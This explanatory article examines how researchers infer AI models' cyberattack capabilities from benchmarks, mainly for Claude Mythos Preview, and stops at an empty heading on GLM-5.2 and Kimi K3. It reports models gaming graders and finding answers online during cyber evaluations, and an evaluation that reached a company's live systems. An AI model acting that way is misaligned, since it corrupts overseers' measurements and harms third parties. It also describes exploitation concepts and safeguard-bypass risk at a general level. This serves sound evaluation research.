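# Inferring an AI model's attack capabilities from benchmark results when it cannot be tested directly

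## What researchers infer, and why they cannot simply test

An AI model's attack capability is what the model can do toward a cyberattack when it tries, such as finding a software flaw, using the flaw to break in or taking over a company's network. A direct test measures this by running the model in a known configuration on attack tasks and observing the result. Outsiders often cannot run such a test because the developer has restricted the model, has not released it or has not built it yet. Security teams and policymakers then rely on indirect evidence, mainly scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), results from similar models and trends across earlier models.

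Many researchers could not test Claude Mythos Preview directly. When its American developer, Anthropic, announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and promised access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Everyone else had to rely on published descriptions. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, called it "strikingly capable" at security tasks. A chart showed it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, on the CyberGym benchmark. Verdent's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a software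 vendor's summary, gives the two scores as 83.1% and 66.6%.

In April, outside defenders such as a hospital's security team had to judge from a chart, some worked examples and the developer's claims how much to worry. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its vetting.

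### The parts of an attack

Such a team can learn different things from a chart depending on which part of an attack the benchmark covers. An attacker needs a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an input do something the programmer never intended. Security people call it a zero-day if the software's developer does not know about it, and an N-day if the developer has already published a fix (a patch). An N-day is still useful against any machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The attacker then writes an input that triggers the mistake, typically crashing the program. This input is called a proof of concept. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach the bug, not that anyone can do harm with it.

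Exploitation is the work of turning a bug that crashes a program into an attack that does harm. Many serious bugs let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. From such a bug the attacker builds primitives, which are small, reliable abilities such as reading any chosen memory address, and combines them until the target runs the attacker's own code. Arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target, is the most severe outcome in exploit benchmarks. Defences against exploitation include address randomisation, which places a program's memory at unpredictable locations, and sandboxes, which confine untrusted code to one part of memory.

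*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a run that shows how far apart a crash and an exploit can be. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The ordinary version printed a harmless error. GPT-5.4 worked out what kind of object would confuse the engine, used it to read memory just outside the permitted area, extended that to reading any address, and then made the engine run a program with privileges it should not have had. Several standard defences were off during this run, and when the researchers switched them back on, the model no longer achieved code execution.

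An attacker who compromises one machine usually steals passwords and keys from it, uses them to enter neighbouring machines (lateral movement), and continues until the valuable data is within reach. Each step depends on earlier ones, so errors accumulate, and a model that can perform each step separately may still fail to complete the whole attack.

### Six benchmarks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. It measures a task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Optional subtasks can guide a model through the steps. Without these subtasks, no model in 2024 solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes.

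*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. It uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities, since patched, from 188 software projects. The model gets the unpatched code and a text description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Other settings give the model less help (only the code) or more (the crash location, then the patch).

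*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far a model can get beyond causing a crash. It gives the model one of 41 known flaws in the V8 engine along with the patch, leaves the engine's defences on, and allows 300 turns, each a round of thinking plus one action. Automatic checks record which of 16 steps the model reaches, from running the faulty line of code to arbitrary code execution.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. Standard defences are off by default. A run succeeds only if the model retrieves a protected flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw.

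"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack through a chain of dependent steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built it with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

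The sixth, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, is private. Irregular tests models for AI developers, and its benchmark consists of multi-stage scenarios modelled on real incidents, with monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also means that outsiders have to trust Irregular's description of them.

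These benchmarks soon become saturated, meaning that the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates strong models. Armadin, a security company, had concluded by the end of 2025 that the public ones were "totally saturated", its co-founder David Slater told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). CyberGym's best score rose from about 20% in mid-2025 to 83.1% in April 2026.

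### Why outsiders cannot run the test

Restricted access, as with Mythos Preview, is the most obvious obstacle to testing. Access depends on contracts and vetting, which exclude most people who want to test the model.

The limits on testing Kimi K3, a Chinese model, were more temporary. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the parameters that make up the model, by 27 July. Anyone can download, run and modify a model once it is open-weight, meaning its weights have been published. Until then, testers depend on whoever hosts it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 early, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the specifics of the hosting restricted them to a selection of their tests. They estimated its overall ability from ExploitBench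 alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

Publicly sold models can be untestable too, because of their safeguards: developers train them to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitors. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym under a programme for approved researchers that turns the filters off. The model produced 120 working exploits, but none when the default filters were on. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model took any action, and in the rest it only explored its environment. A researcher without approved access would therefore have recorded a score of zero because of the filters, not because the model lacked skill.

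Developers keep some models in-house. Outsiders may have neither access to such a model nor any scores for it, and may first learn of its abilities through an accident. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews one such accident from July 2026, when a hacking evaluation at OpenAI reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

Some models cannot be tested because they do not exist yet. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who plans a security budget around that forecast is estimating the attack capability of models that developers may not have trained yet.

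### From a score to an attack

An estimate for a model that nobody has tested has to pass through five links:

1. the recorded score;
2. the tested model's ability in the setup that produced the score;
3. the ability of the untested model;
4. what the deployed system gives an attacker;
5. success against real, defended targets.

At every link, the estimate can be wrong in two directions. An optimistic estimate puts the model's attack capability too low, which makes the model look safer than it is, while a conservative estimate puts it too high, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators sometimes use these words the other way round. When AISI writes that earlier estimates made with small budgets were probably "too conservative", it means that they were too low, which makes them optimistic in the sense used here.

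Models sometimes cheat on benchmarks, and undetected cheating inflates the recorded score, so an estimate based on it errs on the side of caution by overstating the model's attack capabilities. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where a model obtains information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic grading. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. CAISI traced these to OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which had found flags or walkthroughs on the internet. AISI's later cheating rates for cyber evaluations are higher, ranging from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

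Strict scoring can understate a model's capabilities. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, of which 157 count as successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 count. In the other cases, the models broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given, often one they found while studying it. Excluding these cases makes sense for comparing models on equal terms, but the larger number is probably a better measure of how dangerous a model is. Percentages can also understate capability, because nobody knows how many of the benchmark's 898 flaws are exploitable. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws, but may be a larger share of the exploitable ones. All the experiments together, including longer runs, produced exploits for 239 flaws.

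A benchmark score measures a model's ability in a particular setup, including its tools, instructions, time limit and hints. One influence that can inflate the score is contamination, meaning the model saw the tasks or answers during training. The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are public, and some have published write-ups. Lee and Brumley prevented rote copying from working by reshuffling memory between rounds, which defeated 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses. They saw models recall general techniques, as a human expert would, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

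Readers who forget about the hints will also overestimate the model's capabilities, which errs on the side of caution. A model that exploits a flaw when given the patch has not shown that it could find the flaw itself. ExploitBench's hint is realistic for attacks on unpatched machines, because real attackers have the patch too, but for zero-day attacks it is a large advantage that real attackers would not have.

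Factors that lower a score are harder to see from outside. Getting a model's best performance takes elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. Much of that work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When Lee and Brumley added automatic coaching messages to their harness, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the V8 sandbox rose from 13 to 22. With the same messages, the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures that ended runs early rose sharply. So no single harness is fair to every model, and a mediocre result may be due to the harness.

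Limits on time and tokens have a more predictable effect. A token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore how long it can work. AISI finds that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate capability, most of all in newer models. Time limits can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past the old limit. The two-hour score was about right for the weaker model but too low for the stronger one, so it also understated the gap between them.

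Researchers who can't test a model have to infer its ability by assuming that it resembles other models in some known way. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, and the assumption can fail even between models from the same developer. Mythos Preview scored a quarter higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, but on ExploitGym it produced more than ten times as many exploits, 157 against 15. Anyone who had judged its skill at exploitation from the CyberGym chart alone would have badly underestimated it, even though the chart was accurate.

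Ranking models by total score also hides differences between them. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym overall, but GPT-5.5 produced 22 kernel exploits while Mythos Preview produced 12, and Wang and colleagues regard the kernel tasks as an especially important signal of advanced skill. Statisticians can place models on a common scale with an item response model, which estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together, but that scale still hides differences like this one.

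Benchmark results for one version of a model may not apply to a later version with the same name. Developers save versions during training, called checkpoints, and may give testers one and later another. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a second range, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

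A model's full capability is what it can do with good tools and instructions and with its provider's safeguards off. Its available capability is what a given user can get from it as deployed. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits correctly measure its full capability, and its result of zero correctly measures its available capability. Using the 120 to describe what a stranger with an ordinary account can do errs on the side of overestimating the risk.

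Using the zero, however, is optimistic, and that may be the more dangerous error. Wang and colleagues obtained it with their default prompt and did not report trying to get around the filters, as an attacker would. Some safeguards barely interfere; Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. If a model's weights are open, an attacker can also modify it. Skilled users can also add abilities that the model lacks on its own. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise.

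**Success against real, defended targets.** Most of what the benchmarks leave out would make attacks harder. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines with a deliberately built route through them. It has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real intruder must first obtain. ExploitGym gives some idea of how much defences alone can do. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with standard protections on, Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. Even a completed exploit may fail on a slightly different version of the software, and it still has to evade security tools once it runs. Lee and Brumley therefore warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

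Benchmark results can also understate what attackers could do. ExploitGym allows each model one attempt per flaw, whereas criminals can try again, choose the weakest of many targets and have a human expert finish what a model started. Estimating the expected harm requires a separate calculation that includes victims and losses. The firmest conclusions at this step of the inference are lower bounds. When Mythos Preview first completed AISI's range, the institute concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not tell from the test whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks.

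## Claude Mythos Preview: judging a restricted model from other people's scores

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and at turning them into working exploits. It wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both. Much of the later argument conflated the claim about finding vulnerabilities with the claim about exploiting them.

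The announcement's examples included a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, it had chained several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. In a technical post, Anthropic put Mythos Preview "in a different league" from Opus 4.6, which had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but had turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

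Almost nobody outside the partner organisations could check any of this, and even an invitation did not guarantee access. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a file-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts accepting an offer of access from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project and signing a contract, then waiting weeks without receiving access. Eventually someone with access ran a scan and sent Stenberg the report.

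The security expert Bruce Schneier soon argued that GPT-5.5, a generally available model, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. His *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited AISI's tests of the two models. His essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said there was no reason to believe that Mythos Preview was unique. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, placed the newest models on a longstanding trend in *The AI Security Landscape* and denied that there had been an unexpected jump.

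Some people also cited GPT-5.5's weeks on sale without a catastrophe, which is weak evidence about either model's full capability. GPT-5.5's default filters cut its exploits on ExploitGym from 120 to none, so the lack of a catastrophe may only show that the filters worked or that attackers were slow to adopt the model. The two models' similar scores were a better argument and still had to be explained.

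### Putting fifteen benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the matter from public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). The group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber ECI (Epoch Capabilities Index). The benchmarks include the six described earlier, AISI's and OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks, and SCONE-bench, where models steal simulated money from flawed blockchain programs. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence.

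All the scores came from other people's tests. Epoch AI read some off AISI's charts and took others from public leaderboards, papers and system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Most of the tests give a model one attempt per task, but SCONE-bench counts the best of eight, and OpenAI's cyber ranges count a success in any of sixteen. These differences matter less than one might expect because the method estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark. If every model gets the same rule, a generous one only lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

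The statistics come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out a simple item response model. CAISI uses a version of the same approach for Chinese models. For one model on one benchmark the formula is:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals D has a predicted score of 50%.
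- a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability rises. It is low when a benchmark mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones.
- exp is the exponential function, which here bends the line into an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%.

An invented model with an ability of 150 has a predicted score of about 73% on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. The model's ability is 5 points above the difficulty, 5 times the slope is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73.

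In practice, the scores are known and the abilities have to be estimated from them. Suppose the same invented model scores 73% on that benchmark and 40% on a second one with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope. The first score alone implies an ability of 150 and the second an ability of 153, so no single value fits both exactly. The method picks the ability that gives the smallest sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Here that ability is about 152.

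The real calculation also has to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes two stages for the current version of the index, which includes 34 additional cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI first fits the general and cyber benchmarks together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It then holds those values fixed and estimates each model's ability again from its cyber scores alone. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

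A predicted score depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, so the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. This makes every subject's index rise at the same overall pace, so the indexes can't show whether AI improves faster at hacking than at mathematics. They can still show a sudden jump by one model within a subject.

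Epoch AI gives a model a subject score only if the model has results on at least two benchmarks in that subject, because a single result would be too noisy. Two is still a low minimum; for the original general index, Ho and colleagues required at least four.

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. For each model, it draws at random from the model's benchmark results, putting each back after drawing it, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out, and then recalculates the model's ability. The current version does this 2,000 times, each time also varying the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes, and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% interval. If a model's high score depends on a few benchmarks, its estimated ability changes a lot between draws and the interval is wide. The interval does not cover errors that resampling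 does not correct, such as weak elicitation across all the tests or a score recorded for the wrong version of a model.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. It still works tolerably well, and their formula explained 71% of the variation on average across general benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A cyber index has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

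### Why near-perfect scores hide differences

Two models of quite different ability can get nearly the same score because the S-shaped curve is almost flat near the top. Near the middle, where the curve is steep, a small difference in ability produces a visible difference in score.

Suppose two more invented models have abilities of 165 and 170, and the slope is still 0.2. They should score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145, which most readers would call a tie. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165, they should score 50% and 73%.

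Reading ability back from a score turns the problem around. At the top of the curve, a tiny error in the score becomes a large error in the ability. For a score p, written as a fraction, the curve's slope is a × p × (1 − p), and dividing a one-point scoring error (0.01) by that slope shows how far the ability estimate moves. With the invented slope of 0.2, the results are:

| Score | Ability above the benchmark's difficulty | Shift in estimated ability from a one-point scoring error |
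|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| 98% | 19.5 | 2.6 |

A one-point error therefore distorts the estimate about thirteen times as much at 98% as at 50%. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, so one badly written task or one lucky guess could outweigh a real difference between two strong models.

Benchmarks can also saturate well below 100% because some tasks are impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerability descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it treated 95% as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview's result from 83.1% to 87.5%. It suspects this correction is too small, because CyberGym's instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that frontier models cause some crash in at least 95% of cases when any flaw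 counts. If the true ceiling were 90%, the rescaled score would be 92.3%, and the estimated ability would rise by 2.7 points, using the invented slope from above.

ExploitGym needed a larger correction. Its creators told Epoch AI privately that they think 60 to 70% of the 898 flaws allow arbitrary code execution when the standard defences are off. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 flaws. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27% (157 exploits) and GPT-5.5's from 13% to 21% (120 exploits). The exact ceiling hardly matters here because both models are far below it, and Epoch AI reports similar results for any ceiling of 50% or more.

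The benchmarks people first used to compare the two models were the wrong ones, because Mythos Preview had little room left to improve on Cybench and CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 was close behind. Cheng and colleagues write that in April no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do. Their results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared on 22 May, nine days after Schneier's post on GPT-5.5. Schneier's comparison fairly reflected the scores available at the time, but it was an optimistic estimate of Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation.

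### Seven months ahead of trend

With the harder benchmarks included, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview came about 7 months earlier than expected from the straight-line trend in cyber ability since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 came about 3 months early, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is well above the trend, so the claim of a jump looks fairly safe. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain on the index alone, since their intervals overlap, but the individual benchmarks are better evidence for it. Cheng and colleagues report that in ExploitBench's standard harness, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in the V8 engine, and no other model did so on any. The only other success on the leaderboard, on two flaws, relied on a proprietary harness.

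The quality of the exploits supports the same conclusion. For one of the V8 flaws, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. That reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one try. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two authors, had once discussed the same approach privately with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

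The figure of 7 months is best treated as rough. Much of the jump comes from a few benchmarks (ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench), which probably explains why the interval is so wide. Two of them were new, and Ho and colleagues warn that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. If it did so here, it also overestimated the capability of the one model that did well.

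The SCONE-bench comparison seems to mix two sets of tasks, and nobody has shown that they are equally hard. Epoch AI entered 100% for Mythos Preview, citing a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. In Cheng and colleagues' post, that remark refers to an updated set of 12 recent exploits. Most of the other models' scores come from a chart covering all the exploits in the original benchmark, which has 405 contracts. One advantage of the recent set is that none of its exploits was public when the models' training data ended.

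All of these problems would make the estimate too high, and hence conservative, but one omission lowers it. Epoch AI had to leave out Mythos Preview's result on AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", which no other model had ever finished. AISI reported how often Mythos Preview completed the range, but not the average number of steps it completed, which the index needs.

### Two checkpoints under one name

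The two models looked alike partly because of saturation and partly because results for two different checkpoints circulated under the name "Mythos Preview". Some testers had received an early checkpoint before the announcement, while the Project Glasswing partners got a much stronger one on 7 April.

AISI first evaluated the early checkpoint, which succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. On the range "The Last Ones", it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, as often as the early checkpoint. It was about right to conclude from these results that the two were equals, but a mistake to conclude the same about the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

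Other early evidence had the same defect. The CTI-REALM score for Mythos Preview came from the early checkpoint, as did a test result from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes METR as saying that it evaluated an early version during a limited window in March, and judges the headline result to be on trend. A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the confusion between versions and listed these tests among the less impressive results that the confusion explained.

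AISI's direct tests of the April version broke the tie because the newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" twice as often as the early one and also completed "Cooling Tower". The early checkpoint had got stuck in that test's office network and never reached the industrial controls behind it.

Ten attempts is a small sample, though. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is harder to dismiss as luck, because no model had finished that range before. Both changes also go in the same direction as the exploit benchmark results.

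AISI's shorter tasks could no longer be used to distinguish between the models. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Tests can therefore saturate even when testers can run the model themselves. They still need tasks that are hard enough, and here only the long ranges were.

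Outsiders could have avoided the checkpoint error if each published score had come with a checkpoint date. Without dates, the error was almost impossible to detect from the scores, because each score was correct for the checkpoint tested.

### Finding flaws is a separate question

Nearly all the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure exploitation, often of a weakness that somebody has already pointed out. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest is a private Anthropic test in which models have to find flaws and then exploit them, with the lowest level of credit given for causing a crash. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a clear difference but much smaller than the gap on ExploitBench.

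Analysts disagree about how much the model improved at finding vulnerabilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, calls the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI thinks the large advance was in exploiting vulnerabilities and that it is unclear how much, if any, progress the model made in discovering them.

The strongest evidence for a large advance comes from the partners. Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations entered in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the June count at about 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before the model's release.

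Individual partners were also enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The LessWrong essay attributes 271 of the 423 security bugs that Firefox fixed in April to Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it also used OpenAI's models and did not separate their contributions from Mythos Preview's. All these companies had received free credits from Anthropic, so they are not neutral.

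The larger problem is that spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the partners, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme, Daybreak. If many organisations search their code much harder, they will find more flaws with any competent model, so CVE counts could have spiked much as they did even if earlier models could have found the same flaws. Testing this would require giving an older model the same code and budget, and none of the partner reports describes such a comparison.

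The security company XBOW came closer because it tested several models on the same task. According to the LessWrong essay, XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview also clearly beat GPT-5.5 when both had to work from a website's code without probing the live site. However, XBOW's benchmark is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm the details.

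A second vendor's test had the opposite result. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested for one type of flaw, where a website lets a user open another user's records by changing an identifier. Mythos placed 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found. But Semgrep scored Mythos with an AI judge and the others by exact matching, and Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well Mythos could find this type of flaw if asked to look for it.

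#### AISLE's small models

The most widely cited argument against Anthropic's claims about vulnerability discovery came from AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* isolated the relevant code from vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

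On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight models reconstructed the whole problem and another reconstructed part of it. Others failed completely, including one that had rated the FreeBSD flaw perfectly and then declared the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concludes that ability in this field is uneven, with no single best model, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

The experiment skipped the hardest part of the search, which is finding the vulnerable code. FreeBSD has a huge number of functions, but AISLE gave its models the vulnerable one and explained where its input came from. For OpenBSD, AISLE also told them to consider how certain comparisons behave when a counter wraps around, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the tests were narrow and don't show small models discovering and exploiting such flaws unaided. AISLE argues that a well-designed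 harness would narrow the search. It later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models in a fuller system, but according to the LessWrong essay, AISLE didn't claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

The first version of the test also had no safe code in its FreeBSD task, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have got full marks. After a reader pointed this out, Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired function. Only one recognised in all three runs that the flaw was gone, and three raised a false alarm in every run. In a real search, where nearly all the code is safe, such models would give their users far too many false alarms unless another part of the system filtered them out.

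Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a task meant to be more realistic. The models received the whole file that contained a flaw and a simple instruction to find the vulnerability, with eight runs per model. According to the LessWrong essay, none of them correctly identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. This undercuts the idea that older models would have found the same flaws with a simple prompt. But eight runs is a small search, so the results don't show what the models would have found with a better harness and a budget like the partners'.

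AISLE's own results support Anthropic on exploitation. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of attack code, but the flaw let an attacker deliver only about 304 at a time. Mythos Preview split the code across 15 requests. When Fort gave the small models the same problem, none proposed this. Several proposed other plausible-looking workarounds, but nobody ran them.

#### The curl scan

The best-known negative result comes from the curl maintainers. Their code was an unusually hard target because they had already checked it with several AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, over the previous eight to ten months. That work led to between two and three hundred bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The Mythos scan covered 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one, of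 low severity. Three of the others were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fourth was a bug with no security impact. (Epoch AI counts all four rejected reports as false positives.) Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and called the hype "primarily marketing".

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and had left few for Mythos Preview to find. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that curl is exceptionally well tested and gives attackers few ways in, so a short list of flaws may reflect curl's security more than the model's limits.

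Later findings weaken that excuse, because they show that there were still flaws to find and the scan missed them. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in late May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. Only one of them came from the Mythos scan. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Fort adds that AISLE found six more in the code after the maintainers had fixed what Mythos reported. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports three further flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there.

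The strength of the curl result as evidence about the model depends on how well the scan was set up. Someone outside the project ran a single scan, and Stenberg had no chance to try different prompts. The twelve flaws, by contrast, came from many researchers using many tools over several weeks. The result is good evidence that one run of Mythos Preview does not find every flaw in a codebase, and that rival systems can find flaws it misses. It is much weaker evidence about the most the model could find with careful elicitation, and using it to measure that would probably understate the model's capabilities.

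Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in discovery may be that its reports are easier to trust. Besides the five supposed vulnerabilities, the curl report described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Cloudflare, another partner, also noticed a low rate of false positives. Epoch AI suggests that this comes partly from the model's skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. For the people who read the reports, fewer false positives could matter more than a longer list of findings. By late May the curl team was receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day checking them.

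## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: estimating how many months a model lags

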